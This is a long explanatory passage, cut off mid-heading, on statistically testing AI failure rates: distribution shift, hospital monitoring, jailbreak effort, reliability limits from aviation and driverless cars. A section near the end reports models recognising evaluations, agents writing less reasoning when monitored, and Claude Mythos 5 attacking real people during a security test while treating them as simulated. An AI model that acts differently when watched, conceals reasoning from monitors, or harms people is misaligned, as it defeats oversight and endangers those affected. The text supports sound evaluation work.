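*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes three changes that can make a medical AI system perform worse even when no one modifies it.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the correct output for each input stays the same. The X-ray system from the earlier examples fails on 0.1% of sharp images and 4.1% of blurred ones. If the share of blurred images rises from 10% to 30%, its failure rate rises from 0.5% to 1.3%.

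In label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the cases within each class look the same as before. Suppose a system misses 5% of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm on 0.2% of images without pneumonia. When 5% of the images show pneumonia, it fails on 0.44% of all images. During an epidemic in which 20% show pneumonia, it fails on 1.16%, although it's no worse at recognising either class.

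In concept drift, the correct output for the same input changes. Suppose a new medical guideline counts a certain faint shadow as pneumonia, and 1% of images have this shadow. If the system always labels these images "no pneumonia", which used to be correct, its failure rate rises by one percentage point. Monitoring only the inputs can't detect this, because the images haven't changed.

These changes can happen when a system moves to a new hospital or over time in the same one. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* warns that a gradual decline at a single site may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring.

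### How much can the failure rate rise?

The failure rate is an average over all inputs in the domain:

p = sum over the inputs x of P(x) × f(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of input x, and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on it. If no input becomes more than w times as frequent, no term in the sum can grow by more than a factor of w. Therefore

new failure rate ≤ w × p

When blurred images go from 10% to 30%, w is 3 and the bound is 1.5%, slightly above the actual 1.3%. For the epidemic, w is 4 and the bound is 1.76%, compared with an actual 1.16%. A developer who wants a 1% claim to hold after any threefold change has to establish a failure rate of a third of a percent in the test, which takes 898 cases without a failure instead of 299. The bound doesn't cover concept drift, which changes f(x) itself.

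The factor w has to hold for every input, not just for the recorded groups. Blurred images may have tripled because the hospital bought more portable scanners. If images from those scanners are now 50 times as frequent, w is 50 rather than 3, and the bound is too loose to support most practical claims.

An input that never occurred in the tested domain has no finite w, so it needs a different bound. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that the system fails on every such input, because there are infinitely many kinds and nobody can test a representative sample of them. If a share ε (epsilon) of the inputs comes from outside the domain, then

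new failure rate ≤ (1 − ε) × p + ε

For small rates, this is about p + ε. If 1% of inputs are foreign, a bound of 0.01% becomes about 1.01%. Establishing the 0.01% bound at 95% confidence takes 29,956 test cases with no failures. With 2,995 such cases, the developer would have established a bound of 0.1%, which becomes about 1.1% after release. The other 27,000 or so cases therefore lower the bound after release only from about 1.1% to 1.01%.

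In the stop-sign example, with its target of 0.2%, a vehicle might cross into France, or Germany might introduce a new design for the sign. Kläs and colleagues therefore let ε grow with time and estimate it from past vehicle locations, recorded images and the rate at which signs have changed. For one point in time they estimate ε at 0.05%, which leaves 0.15% for failures inside the domain. With 100,000 test images and 99.99% confidence, the system may then miss about 106 signs instead of 149. Once ε reaches 0.2%, no test result can support the claim any more.

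Kläs and colleagues write that statistics alone usually can't supply ε and that the experts who estimate it should be pessimistic. A claim about future use therefore rests partly on expert judgement, however many cases the tester runs. The developer can avoid this by limiting the claim to inputs inside the domain. The claim then stays true, but the hospital still gets wrong labels on the foreign images.

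### Measured differences between test and use

Few developers publish a model's failure rate from before release alongside its rate in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, is an exception. The team took random ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After release, the team ran the same checks on real replies. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

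Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

To separate the effect of new conversations from that of the test set-up, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from the period when the model was in use. The change in conversations explained little of the largest errors, and without the other problems the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Most of the error arose because the test set-up didn't reproduce the real product exactly. This is like testing lamps at a slightly different voltage from the one in the buyer's house.

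The forecasts were also less accurate with older conversations. When Williams and colleagues repeated them with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. The rates also typically varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this.

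A developer who expects the failure rate in use to be up to five times the rate in testing could aim for 0.2% in the test to support a claim of 1% in use. This takes 1,497 test cases with no failures. A fivefold margin would have been too small for calculator hacking, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

Changes over several years can be larger. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares older models that predict a patient's risk of suicide with a "newborn" model, trained in the same year as the test data. It compares them by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. A model trained on pooled data had an AUC that was on average 5.14% lower than the newborn model's after two years and 12.1% lower after eight. If the newborn model's AUC were 0.85, for example, an eight-year-old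 model's would be about 0.75.

These numbers measure how far an old model falls behind a new one, which isn't quite the same as how far it falls below its own original test result. Converting them into failure rates would also require knowing which scores count as high risk. But they are a good reason not to rely on an eight-year-old test. The decline isn't always fast, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes research in which models remained effective for more than a year after training.

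### Catching foreign inputs

If a program detects an input from outside the domain, the vehicle can slow down, hand control to the driver or switch to a simpler algorithm. Only the out-of-domain inputs that the program fails to detect then count towards ε.

Some foreign inputs are easy to detect. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of them come from vehicles outside Germany and that a GPS check catches 99% of those. The check then removes 49.5% of the foreign inputs, which lowers ε from 0.05% to about 0.025%. The system can now miss about 127 of the 100,000 test signs and still pass, instead of 106.

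More general detectors measure how similar a new input is to the test inputs. Kläs and colleagues recommend them but don't think their effect belongs in the calculation. A tester can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm by running it on images from inside the domain. Measuring how often it catches images from outside the domain would require a random sample of everything outside, which nobody can define. A detector that catches every snowstorm in a trial may still miss the new sign design.

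A system can also flag its own doubtful outputs inside the domain. In the stop-sign example, such a check catches 85 of about 200 failures, which shows with 99.99% confidence that it catches at least 30% of failures. If the vehicle handles each warning safely, only failures without a warning count, and the permitted failure rate in the test rises from 0.15% to 0.21%. This works only if the test produces enough failures to measure the detection rate, and five missed signs would provide hardly any evidence.

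### Sampling during use

Once the system is in use, a hospital can apply acceptance sampling in almost its original form. Last month's images and the labels the system gave them are a finite lot that already exists. If the hospital takes 1,800 images a month and finds no failures in a random sample of 275, it can say with 95% confidence that the system failed on less than 1% of that month's images. Changes in the inputs don't invalidate this result, because the sample comes from the actual cases. But the result applies only to the past month, and doctors may have acted on wrong labels before the hospital checked the sample.

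Somebody also has to determine the correct label for each sampled image. A radiologist who reviews every image anyway could do this with little extra work, but may be influenced by the system's label. Nessler and colleagues describe users as mistrustful of an AI assistant at first and overconfident after some time. It's therefore better if the person checking the sample doesn't see the system's label beforehand. For a system that predicts suicide risk, the correct answer may not be known for years.

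*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a study that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after release. The paper adds that clinicians often do the checks by hand and only sporadically. If they choose the cases themselves, the results don't support a failure-rate claim.

### Alarms for a rising failure rate

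A hospital can set a rule for when to investigate. Suppose the system had a failure rate of 0.25% at release. The hospital checks 500 random cases a month and raises an alarm if at least five of them are failures. The binomial formula gives:

| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm in a month | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.9% | about 9 years |
| 0.5% | 10.8% | 9 months |
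| 1% | 56% | 1.8 months |
| 2% | 97% | 1 month |

False alarms are rare under this rule, and a jump to 2% almost always sets off an alarm within a month. But if the rate doubles to 0.5%, the hospital will take nine months on average to notice, and in that time the system will make about 40 more mistakes than it would have at the old rate. A lower threshold would reveal the change sooner but cause more false alarms, just as a stricter sampling plan rejects more good lots. Combining evidence across months, as in Wald's sequential test, detects small lasting changes faster than judging each month separately.

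An alarm that monitors only the inputs takes less work, because it needs no verdicts. For example, a program can compare this month's images with an earlier set and report a difference. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) notes that the training data of a commercial product are usually unavailable, so it uses a portion of the data from real use, on which the model works as expected, as the earlier set. Somebody therefore still has to check at the start that the model works on those data. If a hospital's images differed from the test images from the first day, a comparison with its own early images would not show this.

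An alarm on the inputs also can't distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones. A new scanner might make all images slightly brighter without affecting any labels, while a new guideline could cause many failures without changing the images. An alarm is therefore a good reason to draw a sample and have people judge it, but it can't replace that check.

### Users who search for failures

The inputs can also change because someone is trying to make the system fail. If one in a million typical prompts makes an assistant give dangerous instructions, a random test will almost certainly miss it. But a user who finds that prompt can send nothing else, which makes it a million times as frequent as in typical use. The bound w × p then no longer rules out any failure rate.

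This is why Nessler and colleagues limit their claims about assistants to typical first prompts. Somebody who keeps rewording a question, for example by placing it in an imaginary scenario or asking what somebody else would say, isn't drawing prompts at random. So the failure rate on typical prompts doesn't predict how often the assistant will fail for that person.

Even an unskilled search can succeed. If each rewording independently has a 0.1% chance of working, a user who tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance that at least one works. A user who learns from the answers will usually need fewer attempts.

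Nessler and colleagues go further and write that clever prompting will always be able to produce undesired output, unless a surrounding program cuts off the conversation. The statistical argument doesn't prove this, because a random test can't show whether such a prompt exists. But testing by the UK AI Security Institute supports the claim so far. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some way around its protections.

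The narrower claims about typical first prompts and unrequested unethical content still hold after release, because neither depends on how well somebody searches for failures. For determined users, testers can instead report the effort needed to cause a failure. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, and the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. This time is useful for comparing models, but it isn't a failure rate, and once somebody publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it in seconds.

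Acceptance sampling can also apply to attacks if each whole attack counts as one test case. Suppose a tester picks 59 people at random from a stated group of security experts and gives each ten hours to attack the assistant. If they work independently and none succeeds, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such attempts would succeed. The claim covers only ten-hour attempts by people from that group using the methods they know now, so it doesn't apply to an attacker with a new method.

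### Systems that respond to being tested

A lamp is equally bright on a test bench and in a living room, but a language model may behave differently when a case looks like a test. If a model fails on 0.1% of cases that look like tests and 5% of cases that look like real use, a random sample made up only of test-like cases will give a failure rate of about 0.1%, however large it is. Random selection prevents this error only if the model cannot distinguish tested cases from untested ones.

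Test cases often don't look like real use, so a passed test may not hold after release. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own earlier work into tests and real use. For each kind of ordinary test, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests, compared with 5.4% of the records from real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". This shows that the model could recognise a test when asked, but it doesn't show that the model did so while answering or that this changed its answers.

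AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The testers therefore can't assume that the model treated their cases like ordinary work.

The 96% doesn't show that considering this possibility made the model behave better, or differently at all. To judge the effect, a tester would also need to know how often the model considers the same possibility in real use, and whether it fails more or less often when it does. If it considered the possibility equally often in real use, that would not distinguish the test from deployment.

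Other evidence suggests that recognising a test can affect how a model behaves. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, adds that in OpenAI's own tests, AI agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a program was monitoring them. This is a measured change in behaviour, though not in the failure rate.

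According to the blogger cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. In 43% of the automated audits in Anthropic's published report, a judging model concluded from Mythos 5.2's internal activity that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

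The change can also be for the worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. In simulated repetitions of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. A model that believes it is in a simulation may therefore do things it would avoid if it thought the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating test failures as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

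A tester can't simply discard the cases in which the model mentions a test and count the rest. If the model mentioned a test in 96% of 299 clean cases, only 12 would remain, which would support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 22%. Those 12 might also be unusual. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open models. A simple measurement of that activity could partly separate test questions from real conversations in all six, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. Whether an answer mentioned a test was almost unrelated to how test-like the internal activity was for that question. The test questions also differed from the conversations in topic and style, so the measurement may have picked up some of those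 differences.

The most direct remedy is to build test cases from records of real use. When Williams and colleagues did this with real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the resulting records as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real use. This is harder for agents, which open files and call other programs, because an unreleased model shouldn't act on live systems. The team therefore had another model imitate those programs' responses. When that model had little information, the imitation was easy to spot, and a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could also use the original records, the matching code and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

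After release, the tester can wait until the outputs exist before choosing which cases to check. The hospital or company records everything the system does, then draws a random sample of the records. Because the sample is drawn afterward, nothing in an input can indicate whether its output will be included. However, any failures found this way have already reached users.

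## Which failure rates are too low to establish by testing?

Under the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion test cases without a failure. Most testers run out of time, cases or people to judge the outputs long before that. Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before anyone tested a language model.

### A million years of testing

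Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, such as a long flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a similar requirement for civil aircraft of one failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly enough hours in 30 years to have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

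If the software receives ten inputs a second, it processes 360,000 of them in ten hours, so its failure rate per input can be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Software that only just meets the requirement runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Running several copies side by side shortens the wait for the first failure:

| Copies on test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
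| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These times are averages, and a test that ends at the first failure gives a very imprecise estimate. One copy would have to run for about 3.4 million years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant aircraft system.

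### Fast tests and slow verdicts

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives few inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If K is the number of inputs per hour, t the length of the mission in hours, R the time needed to test one input, and P the permitted probability of failure during the mission, then the average time to the first failure is about

R × K × t / P

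With a tenth of a second per test and the same ten-hour requirement, a system that receives one input a minute still needs 1,900 years of testing. At one input an hour it needs 32 years, at one a day 1.3 years, and at one a month only 16 days. A low input rate probably won't help much in practice, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one. The tester also has to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

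A trained model seems to fit the exception well. An X-ray system might read 60 images a day in a hospital but ten a second in a test. A limit of one in a million requires 3 million images, which one copy would process in three and a half days at that speed. Running more copies would shorten the test and cost little. But the two hospitals in the earlier example take 10,000 images a year between them, so they would need 300 years to supply the images. If a radiologist needs a minute to judge each image, judging them all would take almost 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work.

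The exception therefore applies only if a program can also supply the test cases and judge the outputs. Kim and colleagues could test about 100,000 versions of a maths problem because they generated the versions themselves and knew every answer. For most other tasks, R is the time a person needs to judge an output, however fast the model is.

The gap is widest for large assistants. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Suppose a developer employs 100 people who each judge 500 answers a day, 250 days a year. They would judge 12.5 million answers, which is about seven minutes of ChatGPT's traffic. If they judged every answer correctly and found no failures, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the assistant fails at most once in 4.2 million answers. At ChatGPT's volume, that rate would still allow up to 600 failures a day.

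To show that an assistant fails at most once a day on average, the developer needs to run about as many test cases as the assistant receives requests in three days, and see no failures. For ChatGPT in 2025, that was 7.5 billion test cases, or 600 years of work for the 100 people.

### Why a long clean run isn't enough

If a tester has no particular belief about the software beforehand, a run without failure gives only an even chance that the software will run equally long again without failing. Littlewood and Strigini point out that such a tester must therefore observe a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

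A tester with earlier evidence can start from a stronger belief. In their formula, the probability that software survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

where a and b describe the tester's belief before the test. With a = 1, the software has an even chance of surviving another b + t₀ hours. Suppose that the tester wants this to be a million hours but can test for only 1,000. Then b has to be 999,000, which means that the tester already expected an even chance of surviving 999,000 hours before the test began. The test has contributed a thousandth of the final figure.

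A developer's past projects provide only weak evidence for such a belief. If all ten earlier projects met their targets and the tester started with no opinion about the developer's methods, the chance that the next one does is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92%, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the projects are equally likely to succeed, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. The comparison is even harder for a new language model that was trained differently and on more data than the last.

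### What an industrial standard requires

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. It has four safety integrity levels, and Annex D of its seventh part gives guidance on judging existing software by its operating record. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, work out how much failure-free operation each level requires. Some systems act only on demand, as a reactor's shutdown system does, and others run continuously:

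| Level | Limit per demand | Clean demands, 95% / 99% confidence | Limit per hour | Clean hours, 95% / 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 / 46 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 / 460,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 / 460 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million / 46 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million / 460 million |

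The number of demands in the table is feasible to test even at level 4, and the engineers at Sizewell B ran a test of that size. The hours are much harder to collect, since a single copy of the software would take about 34,000 years to run for 300 million hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC nevertheless highly recommends probabilistic testing for level 4 software, while recognising that this makes ultra-high reliability very difficult to demonstrate.

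Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their records and read off a level. This usually fails, because the numbers hold only under strict conditions:

- Future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones.
- The probability of failure stays constant.
- Each run starts from the same defined state, so that earlier runs can't affect it.
- Somebody has noticed and recorded every failure, including any that another fault has hidden.
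- Nothing unrecorded in the surroundings affects the result.

Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the operating record usually doesn't include that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will fail there despite its clean record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

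Even a very long record can fail to meet these conditions. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, more than level 3 requires. An operating system's state depends on what has happened since it started, so each run from start-up to shutdown counts as one long input, and no such input is likely to occur twice. Ladkin concludes that the record is close to useless for this purpose, although Annex D calls the method particularly appropriate for operating systems.

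The calculation requires only that past and future inputs are random draws from the same distribution, so he is too strict when he writes that exactly the recorded inputs would have to occur again. A test on X-rays, for example, is valid even though no patient's image ever recurs. Showing that the distribution is the same is difficult, because when the failure-rate limit is low, one rare new kind of input can cause enough failures to reach it.

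The condition about the starting state also applies to language models. If every conversation starts from the same empty state, a tester can treat a whole conversation as one demand. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations doesn't meet this condition, and neither does an agent that works for weeks on the same files.

### How many miles for a driverless car?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, apply the zero-failure rule to driving, counting each mile as a test case. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. A driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

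A fleet that is only as safe as human drivers would probably cause deaths within that distance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would need to observe 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate such a fleet's death rate to within 20%. Driving that far would take the hundred cars 400 years. A fleet with half the human death rate would need to drive roughly 3 billion miles to have a 95% chance of showing that it's safer. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so under 4 million injury-free miles would show that a fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do.

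Google's test cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles when the report appeared. Waymo, the taxi service that succeeded them, says its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported a total of over 220 million by the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 17 million miles a month and almost certainly passed 275 million in July.

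Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of each city. Its published percentages imply these counts:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 |

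These differences are far too large to be due to chance. With three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. An independent study of about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate, 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

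The mileage doesn't yet support a claim about deaths. At the national rate, about three people would have died over this distance, and Waymo reports fatal crashes only together with those that cause serious injuries. If none of its three serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound at the end of June was 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. If one was fatal, the bound was 1.75, and if all three were, it was 2.9. The comparison is also limited because Waymo can't classify a crash as serious until it gets the police report, and it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. The national death rate includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's figures come from city streets.

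A separate claim for each city is weaker. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because its cars had none there in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and at that rate there is a 15% chance of having none. In Austin, with 21 million miles and 3.6 expected crashes, the chance of having none is under 3%.

All these claims describe the past driving of a fleet whose software changed along the way. Quartz also mentions the objection that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. The evidence therefore doesn't extend to a new software version driving in a snowy village. It also came from carrying paying passengers rather than from testing before release. Littlewood stresses this difference because some systems have proved extremely reliable in use, although nobody could have demonstrated that reliability in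 advance. Waymo describes the data as retrospective and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are ready.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Since testers can rarely run enough random tests before release, researchers have looked for other evidence to combine with the test results. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a complete prior, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a single statement from the tester, such as "I'm 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10 million". It then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

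Suppose that the limit is L and that the tester believes with probability θ (theta) that the failure rate is at most some smaller value ε. In the worst case, the good systems all fail at exactly ε and the bad ones only slightly more often than L, where tests have the most trouble telling them apart. To reach a 95% probability that the failure rate is within the limit, the tester then needs about

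n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (L − ε)

clean cases. With a limit of one in a million and ε at one in 10 million, the results are:

| Belief before testing (θ) | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 94% | 214,000 |

With an initial confidence of 50%, the method needs more tests than the zero-failure rule, because it makes no optimistic assumptions about the remaining probability. With an initial confidence of 90%, it needs almost three quarters fewer tests than the rule. But if the tester can run only 1,000 cases, confidence rises only from 90% to 90.01%.

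Some versions start from the probability that the software has no faults, an approach Ladkin and Littlewood mention as a way to get more practical predictions. If the tester is 90% sure that a program is perfect, then after any period without failures, the program has at least a 97% chance of running without failure for another period of the same length, instead of 50%, and at least a 93% chance for a period ten times as long, instead of 9%. Testers can rarely justify that much confidence in a trained model.

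Conservative Bayesian inference uses a prior belief in place of the missing tests. It keeps the tester from adding unstated optimistic assumptions to that belief, but it can't show that the stated 90% is right.

### Splitting the claim among components

Engineers often build a reliable system out of less reliable parts. If three programs vote on every output, the system fails only when at least two of them fail at once. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each program fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two programs fail together about three times in a trillion runs (3p²). At one run a second, the system's probability of failure is about one in 100 million per hour, although nobody has tested for a rate below one in a million per run. If the failures are not independent, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

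Experiments don't support the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Littlewood describes a subtler one, which is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

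For example, suppose that 1% of street scenes are hard, and that two pedestrian detectors each miss the pedestrian in 10% of the hard scenes and in none of the others. Each detector fails in one scene in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, both would fail in one scene in a million. But all the failures occur in hard scenes, so even if the detectors fail independently within those scenes, both fail in one scene in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Training both detectors on the same data would probably increase the overlap.

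A moderate amount of testing won't reveal whether programs fail independently. In another example from Butler and Finelli, three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would most likely find no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly takes as many tests as establishing the original claim.

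Littlewood describes a more plausible way to split the claim. At Sizewell B, a primary protection system with 100,000 lines of code has a much simpler, hard-wired backup. Nobody would believe that the complex system is perfect, but the simple one might be. If it has a fault, the engineer assumes the worst, namely that it fails whenever the primary system does. Then

P(both fail) = P(primary system fails) × P(backup has a fault)

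If the primary system fails on one demand in 10,000 and the backup has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the claimed failure rate for the two together is one in a million. Testing that claim directly at 99% confidence would take 4.6 million demands, whereas testing the primary system alone takes 46,000. Relying on the smaller test means assuming that the backup is 99% likely to be fault-free and that any fault in it is unrelated to the demands on which the primary system fails.

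A trained model could serve as the primary system with a simple rule as its backup, but the rule has to work independently of the model. An emergency brake that uses a separate sensor and reacts to any object within two metres might qualify. If the brake instead depends on the trained detector to report a pedestrian, it will miss any pedestrian the detector misses.

### Simulating rare events

A simulator can produce dangerous situations without endangering anyone, and it records whether a car hit a pedestrian, so nobody has to judge the result. Importance sampling can make such situations more common. A related method, splitting, divides a rare event into stages that are less rare.

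Suppose a simulated car comes within two metres of a pedestrian in one run out of 100. The simulator saves those moments and restarts from each one many times, with different random events. One in 100 of these new runs comes within half a metre. The simulator restarts from those moments in the same way, and one in 100 of the resulting runs ends in a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. With 10,000 runs at each stage, the standard error is about 17% of the estimate if the restarted runs are nearly independent. Ordinary random simulation would need over 30 million runs for the same precision.

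This gives a precise estimate of how often the car fails in the simulator. To apply it to the road, the tester has to assume that the simulator contains every important cause of failure, with the right probability, and that the car reacts to simulated images as it would to real ones. If each stage's probability is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the final estimate is off by a factor of eight. If the simulator leaves out one cause of failure that occurs once in 100,000 real trips, an estimate of one in a billion is 10,000 times too low, no matter how many runs were used.

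Real trips can reveal a gap between simulation and reality only at failure rates they could have established without the simulation. Ruling out an unknown cause of failure that occurs once in 100,000 trips takes 300,000 trips without a failure. Simulation is still very useful for finding faults and comparing two versions of a system. Kalra and Paddock call for new ways to demonstrate safety because test driving isn't enough, but they warn that even these may leave the safety of driverless cars uncertain.

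### Extrapolating from the cases seen so far

Developers also estimate rates that they can't measure by fitting reliability growth models to a program's failure rate as engineers find and fix its faults, then projecting the trend forward. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to a program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 repairs. But finding the last of those faults would take an average of 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For five similar programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

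Testing reveals large faults early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and less worth fixing. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which he considers the most serious objection to using reliability growth models for critical software. The cautious approach is to treat a repaired program or a retrained model as new and count only the tests run since the last change.

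Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate over questions instead of repairs. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model gives a certain kind of bad answer. If the bad answer is a particular text, a tester can calculate that probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, even if the model never produces the text. A question with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer therefore still provides information, whereas a test that only counts failures would record another pass.

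They then look at the questions in the sample that are most likely to produce the behaviour being tested for. As the sample grows, the highest probabilities rise in a regular way. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and heatwaves, helps to explain this pattern. On a suitable scale the points lie close to a straight line, and extending the line gives a forecast for many more questions than were tested. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions, for behaviours that included helping users to make dangerous chemicals.

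The forecast uses a straight line in place of the missing tests. It assumes that the untested questions follow the same pattern as the tested ones, but a separate group of questions may not. If one question in 10 million uses a phrase that always produces a dangerous answer, a sample of 10,000 questions will almost certainly miss it, and the other questions' probabilities may not reveal it. A forecast that extends a sample of 10,000 by a factor of 1,000 also covers only 10 million questions, or about six minutes of ChatGPT's traffic in 2025.

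A forecast of this kind is more reliable as a warning than as reassurance. If it predicts dangerous answers within the first day of use, the developer has a good reason to fix the model before release. A prediction of none in a year depends on the line staying straight far beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Butler and Finelli describe the same problem for reliability models in general. A model that is accurate at moderate failure rates may be wrong at very low ones, and no feasible experiment would reveal the error.

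## Do current rules for AI systems require such tests?

EU law limits the risks of sampling plans used to decide whether a batch of electricity meters passes, but it has no such rule for AI systems. The AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against thresholds chosen in advance, without setting a failure rate, number of test cases or confidence level. Its testing requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

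### A law that sets both risks

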